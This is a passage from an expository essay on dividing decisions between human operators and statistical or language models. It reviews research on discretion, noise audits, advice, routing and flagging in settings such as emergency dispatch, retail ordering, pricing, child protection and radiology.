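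Even the recorded facts can be misleading. If a person falls and something heavy lands on them, the call-taker may code the incident as a fall. The standard questions then cover how far the person fell but not the crushing, which may be the greater danger. A clinician who listens in can ask about it. On a call about a choking child, a clinician who hears a baby crying will immediately ask whether that baby is the patient.

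The two dispatchers exchange an update about teams or the overall situation every four minutes on average. Wilson and colleagues believe that entering every change into a machine would be prohibitively burdensome and leave less attention for clinical decisions. The service has already tried a modest version of this by letting call-takers, who mostly have no clinical training, flag calls that might need a specialist team. They missed many suitable cases and flagged many unsuitable ones, and the service eventually removed the feature.

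This is good evidence that dispatchers use facts that a model would lack, but weaker evidence that a model could never have them. Wilson and colleagues tested no algorithm, and three of the five work for the service they describe. Much of what they report about the limits of algorithms comes from staff expectations. Software that transcribed the dispatchers' conversation might capture some of what they now keep in their heads, without any typing. Wilson and colleagues also did not measure how much the extra facts improve decisions. They propose adding a simple score to the call list to help staff choose which calls to open, because the information for that step is already in one system.

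### Costs the model leaves out

An operator with no special knowledge of a decision can still have a good reason to overrule a model that minimises the wrong quantity. Suppose that keeping a case of pasta in a supermarket for an extra day costs 5 cents, and that unpacking it costs 40 cents on a quiet Wednesday but 60 cents on a busy Friday. Delivery on Wednesday instead of Friday adds 10 cents in stock costs but saves 20 cents in labour. A system that counts only stock costs will choose Friday every time, and a manager who overrules it will look undisciplined despite saving 10 cents a case.

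*Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) analysed orders, shipments and sales for 19,417 combinations of item and store at five branches of a supermarket chain. Managers consistently moved orders from peak days to quieter ones. How much they did so depended on features of the product, such as case size relative to average demand, shelf space and the uncertainty of sales. The pattern suggested that managers were taking account of the cost of handling goods in the store and the extra sales that come from having more items in stock, both of which the automated system left out.

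The same study also provides the best reply to the case for discretion. It used Bowman's idea of learning a rule from managers' past decisions to develop a method that adjusts the automated orders as the managers tended to. The method spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same number of days of stock. The managers had been right about what the system left out, but a rule could apply their insight more consistently. However, nobody could have learned that rule from their decisions if the chain had made them follow the original system.

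Some departures from a model's recommendations do not reflect a cost that the model left out. Managers may have different incentives from the company's and may be saving themselves trouble. *Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics*, a summary of research at a large retailer, reports that managers' changes to forecasts can do harm when they come from misaligned incentives or pressure from stakeholders. In a field experiment on automated ordering, *The Value of Auto-Replenishment* (2022), store managers put off orders that the system recommended and rushed to place orders that it did not. The researchers attributed this behaviour to bias. One way to tell whether managers are responding to a real cost is to check whether their departures follow a pattern that such a cost would explain, as the shift from busy days to quiet ones did.

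In the warehouses of the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an algorithm tells workers which box to use and how to pack it. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions on 5.8% of packages. Some departures were improvements by workers who had information the algorithm lacked. Others happened because the instructions were hard to carry out exactly, or because workers preferred not to follow them. Overall, the departures made packing slower.

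Sun and colleagues used machine learning to predict which packages workers were likely to move to a larger box, and changed the instructions for those packages in advance rather than trying to stop workers from switching. They then randomly assigned orders to the old algorithm or the new one. Among the packages predicted to be switched, workers chose a larger box 29.5% of the time under the old algorithm and 23.8% under the new one, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The time saved is stronger evidence that the change helped, because workers naturally have less to change when the instructions already allow for their habits. Olin Business School's *New algorithm predicts and adjusts to human decision-making* (2020) reports a possible saving of more than $2.6 million a year.

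The trial weakens the case for discretion in one respect, because a model that can predict how operators will depart from the algorithm can make some of their corrections for them. It also weakens the case for ignoring operators, because the original algorithm performed worse by not accounting for how people pack.

### When expertise is reliable

For much of their careers, the psychologist Gary Klein studied experts who decide well under pressure, while Kahneman showed how professionals' intuitions go wrong. They expected to disagree when they compared their views in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), but they mostly agreed. Both accepted an earlier definition of intuition as recognition, in which a cue in the situation brings back a memory that supplies the answer.

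Klein's fire commanders are an example. They rarely compared options. They usually thought of one plan, imagined carrying it out, and changed or dropped it if they saw a problem. They could do this because they had more than a decade of fires to draw on, some real and some imagined. Kahneman and Klein argue that such intuition is reliable only under two conditions:

1. The environment is regular enough to provide valid cues. A building usually gives some sign that it is about to collapse. A share price does not give traders a comparable sign, because any public information that predicted it would already have changed the price. Regularity does not require certainty: poker qualifies, since a skilled player can learn to recognise good bets and still lose some of them.
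2. The person has had enough practice, with feedback, to learn the cues. An experienced fire commander may still misjudge a burning skyscraper with damage that the commander has never met before.

Feedback can also teach the wrong lesson. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early twentieth-century physician who seemed able to predict which patients were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues without washing his hands between patients, so his predictions came true because he was spreading the disease.

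An operator's confidence is a poor guide to whether the two conditions hold. While serving in the Israeli army, Kahneman assessed candidates for officer training and felt sure he could tell who would do well. Reports from the training school showed that the assessments had almost no predictive value, yet he still felt certain. An organisation should therefore look at the work itself before it grants discretion. A review that Kahneman and Klein discuss found expertise among grain inspectors and insurance analysts, and poor performance among court judges and people who select staff. Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may be good at checking accounts receivable and bad at spotting fraud, so it makes more sense to grant discretion by task than by job. Larrick and Feiler, in *Expertise in Decision Making*, describe a consensus since the 1990s that expertise emerges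 only under specifiable conditions.

A regular environment helps models as well as people, which weakens the case for discretion. If somebody records the valid cues along with the outcomes, a regression can learn from them. Kahneman and Klein note that experienced clinicians can be better than novices and still worse than a linear model. Reliable expertise therefore supports discretion mainly where people can perceive cues that nobody records.

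Nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit could tell that a baby was developing a life-threatening infection before the blood tests came back positive, but at first they could not explain how. Researchers asked them about specific incidents and identified a set of cues, a few of which were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. So an organisation can make at least some of this knowledge explicit, although someone still has to observe the baby to notice the cues.

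The Welsh dispatchers meet the second condition only in part. The clinicians among them also work shifts in the field teams, so they see what happens to patients after a team sets out. They also regularly discuss cases that surprised them, and records show whether the team gave critical care. But for the 99% of calls that get no specialist team, the dispatchers seldom learn whether one would have helped. On Kahneman and Klein's reasoning, they have better grounds for trusting a decision to send a team than a decision not to send one.

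### Variation worth keeping

Some objections to formulas do not concern their average accuracy. In 1942 the psychologist Gordon Allport complained that even if 80% of delinquents from broken homes reoffend, it does not follow that a particular delinquent has an 80% chance of doing so, because that person will either reoffend or not, for individual reasons. Grove and Meehl answer with the case of a patient who asks how often an operation works. A doctor who replied that the patient is unique and that percentages are irrelevant would not reassure anyone. Until someone knows whether the operation will work for this patient, the percentages are the best guide available.

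That answers Allport on prediction, but it leaves open what a person deserves. Two defendants can be equally likely to reoffend and still deserve different sentences, because one stole under threat and the other for fun. Legislators cannot list every such circumstance beforehand, so judges need some discretion. This argument justifies different sentences for different cases, but it does not explain why the judges in the 1974 study gave different sentences for identical files. They may have reasonably disagreed about what punishment is for, but a defendant's sentence would still depend on which judge happened to hear the case.

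The same case should sometimes get different answers. Welsh dispatchers open more calls when the list is short, and when most teams are out they become more careful about committing the last one. Two identical calls may therefore get different responses on a quiet night and a busy Saturday, and both responses may be right. A noise audit that left out workload would count the difference as occasion noise. In principle, a rule could also account for workload by including the number of waiting calls and free teams, but in Wales the dispatchers keep much of that information in their heads.

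The last argument is that an organisation will find it hard to discover a better rule if everyone follows the same one. The supermarket managers' departures from the system revealed two costs that its designers had missed. If every store had obeyed it, the data would have shown nothing unusual. But an organisation learns from variation only if it records who did what and compares the results. Swapping stories about memorable cases is a poor substitute because it leaves out ordinary successes and failures. Grove and Meehl think a supervised clerk could keep the tally, and that a few hundred cases would be enough to judge a formula.

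An organisation can also create variation deliberately, as Alibaba did when it randomly assigned orders to two algorithms. This gives a cleaner comparison than waiting for operators to depart from the rule, because they may choose to do so on unusual cases. However, a trial can only compare options that someone has already thought of, and in the supermarkets the idea of moving the deliveries came from the managers.

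## The case for dividing decisions between operators and models

A model applies the same weights to every case, and an operator sometimes knows a fact that the model lacks. An organisation that wants both advantages can combine the two in four main ways:

| Arrangement | What happens to a case | What the organisation needs |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | The operator sees the model's answer and then decides | Operators who can tell when the model is wrong |
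| Averaging | A formula combines the operator's answer with the model's | Both answers, as numbers, on every case |
| Routing | A rule sends the case either to the operator or to the model | A way to predict which of them will do better |
| Flagging | Operators decide, and a model picks out inconsistent decisions for them to review | A record of how people usually judge such cases |

Averaging suits prices and forecasts. The title of a 1990 paper by the marketing researchers Blattberg and Hoch ends "50% model + 50% manager", but equal weights are not always best. In the earlier premium example, the underwriter had a mean squared error of 104 and the model had 36. Averaging their quotes equally gives an error of 41, slightly worse than the model alone, while giving the underwriter a weight of one-fifth lowers it to 31. Averaging also works badly for rare exceptions. If a formula gives the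 professor with the broken leg a 90% chance of going to the cinema and a friend says 0%, the average is 45%, which is still far too high.

### Advice to salespeople

An American metals retailer sells aluminium to workshops and small manufacturers. It has thousands of products and no price list, so a salesperson sets a price for each request, and the client almost always accepts or rejects it without haggling. In *Automating the B2B Salesperson Pricing Decisions* ("B2B" means business-to-business), Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer used nearly 140,000 past pricing decisions to build a separate model of each of the firm's 17 salespeople. Like Bowman's production rules, these were models of the operator. They related each person's profit margins to recorded facts such as the weight of the order, the cost of the metal and the client's buying history, and such facts explained about two-thirds of the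 variation in margins.

The firm thought it too risky to replace the salespeople's prices, so the experiment tested the models' prices as advice. It ran for eight working days and covered 2,075 quotes. A salesperson first entered a price as usual. The system then randomly assigned the quote to one of two groups. For about 60% of quotes, the salesperson received an email with the price from a model of that salesperson, and could accept it, edit it or keep the original. For the rest, the salesperson received an email with only a request to confirm or edit the original price. These quotes served as a control, because a second look might improve prices even without a model.

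Average gross profit per product line was $105.11 with the model's price and $94.16 without it, a rise of just over 11%. Clients accepted more of the quotes, while the profit on each accepted quote stayed about the same. The recommendations also seem to have reduced occasion noise. Salespeople tended to cut their margins after a day when many clients had accepted quotes, and the model's prices cancelled most of this effect. However, salespeople were less likely to follow the model after such a day, when they probably felt they needed it least.

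The size of the gain is less certain than its direction. Salespeople who saw the model's price moved towards it on 19.5% of lines, but those who did not see it also did so on 14.1%. The advice therefore changed roughly one price in twenty. Where salespeople left the price alone, clients accepted 51.9% of lines from those who had seen the model's price and 45.4% from those who had not. Most clients accept or reject a whole quote, so a better price on one line may have helped to sell the others, but the difference may also be partly due to chance. If the recommendations had no effect, a difference in profit this large would still turn up in about one experiment in thirty.

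Eight days is also too short to learn how people adapt to a tool. They may start to follow it blindly, stop reading it, or gradually learn when it is right. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, found that only 51 of 274 randomised trials of algorithmic advice dealt with such changes. The problem is worse when a trial randomises case by case, as the retailer's did, because the same person handles cases with and without the advice and may carry habits from one to the other. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer looked for this carry-over and found none, which is reassuring about the experiment but also means the advice did not teach salespeople to set more consistent prices on their own.

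Wang and Baiocchi propose a trial design that would separate these effects. Some operators have the tool throughout, some never have it, some start late, and some lose it partway. Comparing late starters with long-term users would isolate the effect of getting used to the tool. Comparing operators who have just lost the tool with those who never had it would show whether using it had improved or weakened the operators' own skills.

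### Advice in child protection

In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) randomised whether child protection workers had access to an algorithm when choosing which families to investigate, in a trial with a sample of 4,681. With the algorithm, fewer children went to hospital because of maltreatment, especially in disadvantaged groups. Admissions for child injuries fell by 21%, according to the revised paper of February 2026. The 2025 version reported a 29% fall, so the exact figure depends on choices in the analysis or the data. The agency also placed fewer Black children under surveillance, although many people worry that such tools will increase surveillance of Black children.

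Part of the benefit may have come from directing the workers' attention. The 2025 version reports that workers got better at examining other information that the algorithm emphasised. If so, the workers were adding to the algorithm's output rather than just copying it.

A second trial had similar results. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* covers 4,752 referrals over 14 months in Northampton County, where supervisors received a risk score alongside the usual case records. The score led to more foster placements and services for the children at highest predicted risk, and changed little for the others. Later referrals for maltreatment fell, and the researchers found no evidence that racial disparities had widened. The hospital admissions in Grimon and Mills's trial are more convincing than these referrals as an outcome, because a referral depends on someone noticing and reporting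 a family, and the agency's own actions can affect whether that happens.

### When a combination beats both of its parts

All three trials compared people who had a model's advice with people who did not. People with advice can do better than people without it and still do worse than the model alone. Suppose operators are right on 70% of cases by themselves and 75% with advice, and the model alone is right on 80%. The advice helps the operators, but the organisation would get more cases right if the model replaced them.

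A 2024 review and meta-analysis by Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, used a stricter standard, comparing each combination with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI system. According to the summary in *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (Baek, Fu and colleagues, 2026), combinations frequently fail to beat the better of the two. This does not contradict the trials in pricing and child protection, which had no group in which the algorithm decided alone.

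Combining an operator's answers with a model's often fails to improve on the model alone, because the combination can do better only if the operator is right on some of the cases the model gets wrong. In a set of 100 yes-or-no cases, for example, the model might get 80 right and the operator 70. If the operator is wrong on all 20 of the cases the model gets wrong, no way of choosing between their answers can get more than 80 right.

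Suppose instead that their errors are independent. Then both are right on 56 cases, only the model on 24, only the operator on 14, and neither on 6. A referee who always picked the right answer when one of them had it would get 94. A referee who tossed a coin at every disagreement would average 75, which is worse than using the model for everything. To beat the model's 80, the referee has to pick correctly in more than 24 of the 38 disagreements, or 63%, so different errors help only if someone can usually tell which of the two is right.

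The referee's task, like overruling a formula, gets harder as the model improves. If the model is right in 90% of cases and the errors are still independent, the referee has to pick correctly in more than 79% of disagreements.

When a model gives advice, the operator has to choose between the model's answer and their own. At the metals retailer, many salespeople said that the tool might be useful to colleagues but that their own clients were different. They can't all have been right, but some of their resistance may have been well founded. When salespeople had seen the model's price and moved theirs the other way, clients accepted more than half of the lines, a higher rate than for similar changes in the control group. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer suggest that these salespeople had private information, but cannot rule out other explanations because the salespeople chose which prices to change.

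### Routing unusual quotes to people

Routing takes the choice of referee away from the operator. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer did not try it on real clients. They simulated it on 11,621 quotes from the second half of 2016, which required an estimate of how clients would have responded to prices that nobody had offered them. For this they fitted a demand model to the previous 18 months of quotes. It estimates a client's chance of accepting from the price, the order and the client's history. Then, for each quote,

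expected profit = (price − cost) × probability of acceptance.

They used a random forest, a method that averages the predictions of many decision trees, to predict from the details of the order and the client whether the salesperson or the model would earn more. The quote then went to whichever had the higher predicted profit. The simulated totals were:

| Who sets the price | Expected profit | Gain over salespeople |
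|---|---|---|
| Salespeople | $2,417,149 | – |
| Each salesperson's own model | $2,536,058 | 4.9% |
| Models that pool information across salespeople | $2,575,836 | 6.6% |
| Random forest routes each quote to the salesperson or that person's model | $2,606,208 | 7.8% |

The random forest assigned 68% of quotes to the models and 32% to salespeople. They did better than the models on orders with an unusually high or low weight or cost per pound, and on quotes with several items. Columbia Business School's *Robots vs. Humans* (2024), a summary of the research, also lists orders from new customers. In these cases, a model has few similar examples to learn from, or a conversation with the client is most likely to matter.

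A simpler rule did almost as well. If the salesperson's price was close to the model's, the difference was treated as noise and the model's price was used. If the two were far apart, the salesperson's price was used, on the assumption that the salesperson had extra information. Expected profit was 6.7% higher than with the salespeople's prices alone, but the rule saves no labour because a person must still price every quote first. Research at the online retailer Zalando also tries to separate useful overrides from harmful ones, so that the harmful ones can be blocked.

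The benefits also depended on skill. The chief executive sorted 18 salespeople into a more expert and a less expert group. Switching to the models added an average of $14.85 per quote for the less expert group and $5.21 for the experts. Routing then added $3.42 for the less expert group and $9.17 for the experts. The models helped the less expert salespeople mainly by making their decisions more consistent, but the experts were still worth keeping for unusual quotes.

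These simulated gains are less certain than the experimental one. The demand model overestimated the salespeople's actual profit by about 3%, and routing's lead over the individual models is also only about 3%. Some of the error may cancel out because the same demand model is used to evaluate every method. But the model does not include what clients say on the telephone, so its estimates may be wrong for the prices that this private information improves. The pooled models also achieved most of the gain without routing. The 7.8% is not comparable with the experiment's 11%, which came from real clients over a different and much shorter period, so the two figures do not show that advice works better than routing.

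Another simulation suggests that copying operators too closely can reduce profit. Salespeople earned bonuses for reaching monthly profit targets, and they priced lower, relative to their models, when they were still short of a target. Karlinsky-Shichor and Netzer had deliberately left progress towards the bonus out of the models. When they included it, expected profit fell to $2,035,067, well below what the salespeople's own prices would bring in.

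### People, language models and formulas in inventory control

A formula for ordering stock can calculate exactly how much to buy if demand is steady and deliveries are reliable, but it does not account for facts such as swimwear selling in summer. A language model can use such facts and read product descriptions, but it is less precise with numbers. Baek and colleagues tested both on 1,320 simulated stock problems, some with invented demand and some with sales data from the clothing chain H&M. They scored each method by its profit as a share of the maximum possible, which would require meeting all demand with no stock left over. The formula alone scored 0.445, and the language model Gemini 3 Flash alone scored 0.494. Gemini scored 0.538 when it could see the formula's recommendation and override it.

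Whether the formula or the language model should make the final decision depended on whether the formula's assumptions held. When deliveries were reliable, the best method on average was for the language model to forecast demand and the formula to turn the forecast into an order. If demand was also steady, the formula did best on its own, because the language model sometimes treated random changes as trends. When deliveries were erratic and some orders never arrived, the formula kept counting the lost orders as stock on its way and scored only 0.154. The language model could infer that an order was lost, and scored 0.385 when given the formula's recommended order.

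Baek and colleagues then added people. In a classroom experiment, 69 participants played an ordering game with up to three products, under a different arrangement for each product. The average scores, with the two automatic methods for comparison, were:

| Who decides | Who advises | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Nobody | 0.376 |
| Person | Formula | 0.466 |
| Language model | Formula | 0.482 |
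| Person | Formula and language model | 0.534 |
| Language model | Formula, plus a person every four periods | 0.464 |

People who saw recommendations from both the formula and the language model, along with the language model's reasons, did about 10% better than the stronger of two alternatives: a person with only the formula, or the language model with the formula and no person. This comparison is close to the strict standard in the meta-analysis, except that the "person alone" already had the formula's advice.

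The participants corrected the language model mostly when demand suddenly changed, when an order had gone missing, or when a blazer was going in or out of season. The language model handles these same kinds of problem better than the formula does. The participants made different mistakes from the model at the same task, rather than contributing a separate skill. Baek and colleagues describe the people and the model as "independent enough to catch each other's errors".

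Baek and colleagues estimated how far the combination of participant and language model beat whichever of the two would have done better alone. The average gain was clear for one product, uncertain for another and slightly negative for the third, where the language model was already strong. They also calculated that at least 30% to 60% of participants, depending on the product, did better with the language model than either would have done alone. Those minimums come from the largest gap between two distributions of scores, each from only about 20 people, and groups that small can differ by well over ten percentage points by chance. The participants were volunteers in a class, not professional buyers, and had no grade at stake.

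The last row of the table is relevant to organisations that want people to supervise a system from a distance. When the language model placed the orders and people could only send it written guidance every four periods, the score was no higher than when the model worked alone. Baek and colleagues note that a stronger language model, or a better way of passing on guidance, could narrow or reverse the gap between this arrangement and the one in which people decide.

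### Flagging inconsistent decisions

A model can also make operators more consistent without giving them an answer. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues asked 643 members of the public to estimate the prices of 30 New York apartments and then to review their estimates. Two groups reviewed their estimates one at a time, the first without help and the second with the estimates of a linear model trained on actual prices.

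Other groups reviewed pairs of apartments. To choose which pairs to flag, the researchers had first asked 800 other people which of two apartments was more expensive, and trained a model to predict the majority's answer. If someone had priced one apartment at $600,000 and another at $900,000, but the model predicted that most people would consider the first one more expensive, the pair could come up for review. Some participants also learned that they disagreed with the majority, and others just saw the pair. A comparison group reviewed random pairs. The effects were:

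| Method of review | Estimates changed | Average gain in accuracy | Average gain in agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time, no help | 29% | $7,600 | $2,300 |
| One at a time, with the model's estimate | 67% | $104,900 | $122,200 |
| Random pairs | 29% | $400 | −$7,800 |
| Flagged pairs | 39% | $33,100 | $26,500 |
| Flagged pairs, with the majority's view | 43% | $28,100 | $26,300 |

The gain in accuracy is how much closer the estimates came to the true price, and the gain in agreement is how much closer they came to the group's average. Neither unaided review nor random pairs produced a significant improvement, so a second look was not enough by itself. Flagging helped, but telling people the majority's view as well added nothing, perhaps because they could guess it once they saw the two apartments side by side.

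Advice had about four times the effect of flagging. Participants who reviewed pairs could not revise all 30 estimates, which explains part of the difference. Another likely reason is that checking the order of two prices cannot detect an error in their general level. Someone who prices every apartment 20% too low still puts every pair in the right order and gets no flags. This kind of flagging can therefore reduce pattern noise and occasion noise but not level noise, whereas a model's estimate can reduce all three.

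However, the success of the advice depended on the model's accuracy. In a pilot study on predicting whether defendants would reoffend, the model was right only 58% of the time, and its advice did not significantly improve agreement. The advice increased agreement on some cases but also led some people to abandon correct answers.

Like a noise audit, flagging does not require known outcomes, but operators must accept the majority's judgement as a reason to look again. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues warn that pressure towards the majority can silence minority views. For example, an underwriter who knows that the shop next door stores fireworks may charge more and get a flag because the other underwriters don't know this. The underwriter only has to review the decision and can still keep the higher price.

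## How much operators vary in practice

In the earlier premium example, the model did better than the underwriters only because they were so noisy. The choice between operators and models therefore depends partly on how noisy real operators are. Researchers have measured this noise among financial staff, judges, bridge inspectors, doctors and programmers, but they used different statistics, and the test conditions do not always match ordinary work.

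### Differences between operators

The best-known noise audit found a median difference of 55% among an insurer's underwriters. At that difference, one underwriter might ask for $725 and another for $1,275. In an interview in Contagious' *Expert Perspectives*, Kahneman recalls that the insurer's executives had expected about 10%. Claims adjusters, who decide how much to pay out, had a median difference of 43% on identical claims, according to strategy+business.

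*Noise* (Kahneman, Rosenfield and colleagues, 2016, *Harvard Business Review*) describes the audits at two financial firms in more detail. Managers wrote realistic case files, and each employee spent about half a day putting a dollar amount on two to four of them. Everyone took part on the same day so that word could not spread, and nobody told them the study was about consistency.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
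|---|---|---|
| Employees | about 70 | about 50 |
| Cases | 6 | 4 |
| Average difference between two employees | 48% | 60% |
| Range across cases | 34% to 62% | 46% to 70% |
| Average difference among those with five or more years in the job | 46% | 62% |

Executives at these firms had expected 5% to 10%. Experience made almost no difference. Kahneman and colleagues do not say what business the firms were in. One of them may be the insurer, so the two sets of figures should not count as independent evidence.

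If judgements follow a bell curve, two people differ on average by about 1.13 standard deviations. Dividing these percentages by 1.13 gives the noise in the error equation, which was roughly 43% of a typical judgement at firm A and 53% at firm B. Even if firm A's employees were exactly right on average, a model that was wrong by 43% on every case would have about the same mean squared error as they did.

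Judges differ by a similar amount. The Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* describes a study in which the average sentence was seven years and two randomly chosen judges differed by 3.5 years, or half the average.

Bridge inspectors who examine the same structure can rate its condition differently. *Reliability of Visual Inspection for Highway Bridges, Volume I* (2001) describes a US Federal Highway Administration (FHWA) test of 49 inspectors from 25 state agencies. In six routine inspections, they rated the condition of each bridge's deck, superstructure and substructure from 0 to 9. Such ratings help determine which renovations qualify for federal money. For one deck, one inspector chose 3, 13 chose 4, 13 chose 5, 21 chose 6 and one chose 7. FHWA suspects that a newer surface on about a fifth of that deck confused the inspectors.

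If each part of a bridge has only one correct rating, at most 52% of the inspectors' ratings could have been right, because only 52% matched the most common rating for the part. 42% matched the reference ratings from FHWA's own testing centre, and 89% were within one point of them.

The reference ratings can be used to measure bias as well as noise, whereas an ordinary noise audit measures only noise. The published ratings give an average squared noise of about 0.63 across the 18 parts and an average squared bias of about 0.34, so noise accounts for roughly two-thirds of the mean squared error. Averaging the ratings of two independent inspectors would cut the mean squared error from 0.97 to about 0.65. The inspectors rated some parts too high and others too low, so their average error over all the parts was only 0.24 points, which squares to 0.06.

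### The same operator at different times

Occasion noise is harder to measure, because operators may remember a case and repeat their earlier answer. Ashton (2000) reviewed studies of the test-retest reliability of professional judgement, mostly in medicine and psychology, meteorology, human resources, and business. Average reliability varied by area and by whether a study measured consistency within one set of judgements or stability over time. The studies also varied so much in method and quality that Ashton called knowledge of the subject "quite meager". No single reliability figure can therefore describe operators in general.

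The pathologists' test-retest correlation of 0.63, which Collins cites, comes from a 1974 study by the psychologist Hillel Einhorn. Kahneman and colleagues give it as 0.61, but either figure implies that nearly two-fifths of the variance in a pathologist's ratings was occasion noise. That noise would limit Rs, the operator's consistency in the lens model equation, to 0.78 or 0.79. Karelaia and Hogarth found an average Rs of 0.80, so if other operators resembled these pathologists, occasion noise alone could explain their inconsistency.

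In *Inconsistency of Expert Judgment-based Estimates of Software Development Effort*, Grimstad and Jørgensen (2007) asked seven experienced software consultants to estimate how many hours 60 programming tasks would take, in three sessions about a month apart. Six of the tasks came up twice, hidden among the others. One consultant estimated 80 hours for a task the first time and 30 the second. Each consultant gave at least one pair of estimates in which the larger was at least double the smaller. The larger estimate exceeded the smaller by a mean of 71% and a median of 50%, and the correlation between the first and second estimates was 0.7.

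The 71% is a percentage of the smaller estimate, whereas noise audits, whose results often appear beside it, use a percentage of the average. On the audits' measure, the published estimates differed by about 44% when one consultant answered twice and by about 66% when two consultants did the same task. The ratio of 44² to 66² suggests that a little under half of the squared noise was occasion noise and the rest was level and pattern noise. This estimate is rough because it rests on seven people and six tasks. If it is about right, a separate model of each consultant would leave more than half of the squared noise in place.

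Some of the inconsistency cancelled out when Grimstad and Jørgensen added up each consultant's six estimates, as a manager would to plan a project. The typical gap between the two rounds fell from 50% to 36%. They had chosen three consultants with a record of accurate estimates, three with a poor record and one in between, but could not establish whether accurate estimators are more consistent. The correlation between past error and inconsistency was −0.3 for all seven consultants, and 0.4 without one unusual consultant.

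Occasion noise seems to matter less in reading medical images. In *Idiosyncratic biases in the perception of medical images*, radiologists agreed with their own earlier judgements more than with each other's. Their stable individual quirks, which are a form of pattern noise, were also stronger than those of untrained people.

### Tests and ordinary work

Operators in a test may lack information they would have at work. Bridge inspectors normally have the previous ratings and look for changes. In its test, FHWA withheld these records so that each inspector would judge the bridge independently. With the records, inspectors would probably agree more, though some of that agreement would come from repeating a predecessor's mistakes.

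Conditions also differed from normal. The inspectors had 40 minutes for one bridge, but on average they would have expected to spend 90. The light underneath it ranged from 226 lux, like a dim office, to 96,190 lux, close to full sunlight. Some of the apparent difference between inspectors was therefore due to the different days on which they came. FHWA found that ratings were related to the light and to inspectors' eyesight, their fear of traffic and how rushed they felt.

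Some disagreements may not involve a mistake. On FHWA's scale, a 6 means minor deterioration, and a 5 means that the main parts are sound but may have minor cracking or loss of material. A bridge could fit both descriptions almost equally well. If two neighbouring ratings can both count as correct, at most 81% of ratings could be correct, up from 52%, and at least 19% would still be wrong.

Vague cases also make it hard to measure inconsistency in software estimation. Grimstad and Jørgensen describe an earlier study in which 14 project leaders estimated the effort needed for the same project. The estimates averaged 28 person-months, with a standard deviation of 18. Grimstad and Jørgensen don't treat this spread as a measure of inconsistency, because leaders who read an incomplete specification differently may have been planning different software. In their own experiment, the task descriptions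 were clearer than usual, so the consultants may be less consistent at work.

When the 14 project leaders used a formal model, the standard deviation of their estimates was still 14 person-months. A formula gives the same answer only when it is given the same inputs, and in software people usually have to judge those inputs. According to Grimstad and Jørgensen, this may be one reason why experts did no worse than models in most of the 15 software studies in an earlier review. To find out how much noise a formula would remove, an organisation should therefore have several operators fill in the form for the same cases.

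Extra information helps some operators more than others. *Diagnostic Utility of Serial Radiography in Foot Osteomyelitis in People With Diabetes* asked readers to look for bone infection in the same foot X-rays. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.45, lower than the Swedish nurses' 0.60. Radiologists were more accurate than other readers on the first X-rays, but the others improved more when they also saw later X-rays of the same feet. For a clinic where both sets are available, a test that used only the first X-rays would have exaggerated the difference between the two groups.

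### Skill and preference

When one radiologist diagnoses pneumonia more often than another, the first may be more worried about missing a case and so call more borderline X-rays positive. Or the two may differ in how well they can tell pneumonia from healthy lungs. A common standard would help if they differ in preference, but it could do harm if they differ in skill.

The economists David Chan, Matthew Gentzkow and Chuan Yu found a way to tell the two apart in a 2022 study. They compared how often each radiologist diagnosed pneumonia with how often that radiologist's undiagnosed patients turned out to have it soon afterwards. The comparison works if patients reach radiologists more or less at random, so that each radiologist's patients are equally likely to be ill. In this invented example, three radiologists each see 1,000 patients, of whom 100 have pneumonia:

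| | Radiologist A | Radiologist B | Radiologist C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients diagnosed | 120 | 150 | 150 |
| Cases missed | 20 | 15 | 30 |
| Correct diagnoses | 80 | 85 | 70 |
| False alarms | 40 | 65 | 80 |

B finds five more cases than A but raises 25 more false alarms. They may be equally skilled, with B more anxious not to miss anything. C also diagnoses more patients than A but misses more cases. Greater caution should lower the threshold for a diagnosis and lead to fewer missed cases, so C must be less skilled than A.

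The example gives the true number of cases, which a hospital would not know. But random assignment makes that number about the same for every radiologist, so the first two rows are enough to show that C is less skilled. To measure everyone's skill exactly, Chan and colleagues also needed a model of how radiologists turn what they see into a decision.

In the real data, radiologists who diagnosed more patients also tended to miss more cases, which suggests that they differ in skill. Such differences can also lead to different thresholds. If missing pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy patient, a radiologist who finds X-rays hard to read has good reason to diagnose more of the doubtful ones. Ordering C to make only 120 diagnoses would reduce C's false alarms but probably raise the number of missed cases above 30. *The role of diagnostic skill*, a summary of the research published by Microeconomic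 Insights, therefore warns that making decision rates more uniform can be counterproductive when skill varies.

Researchers can measure skill and threshold more directly when they know the right answers. *Observable Classification Patterns and Diagnostic Uncertainty in Parotid Ultrasound* (2026) did so for six examiners who used ultrasound to judge whether growths in a salivary gland were malignant. It measured skill with d′ ("d prime"), the distance in standard deviations between an examiner's typical impressions of malignant and benign growths. It measured threshold separately with the criterion, which reflects how readily the examiner calls a growth malignant.

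The best examiner had a d′ of 2.52 and the weakest 0.83. Examiners with these values who favoured neither answer would classify about 90% and 66% of growths correctly. The two weakest examiners were also the only two who leaned towards calling growths malignant, just as the less skilled radiologists leaned towards diagnosing pneumonia. Six examiners are too few to establish a general rule. But the weakest examiners needed training or help more than a stricter threshold, and an audit that reported only disagreement could have led to the wrong remedy.

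### How much forecasting error is noise

Forecasters may disagree because they know different things, and differences of that kind can make forecasts better. Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021), in *Bias, Information, Noise*, divide forecasting error into the three parts named in their title. They illustrate the parts with a researcher who tosses a fair coin twice while forecasters predict the chance of two heads. Squaring the gap between the forecast and the outcome (1 for two heads, 0 for anything else) gives the error, which averages as follows:

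| Forecaster | Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|
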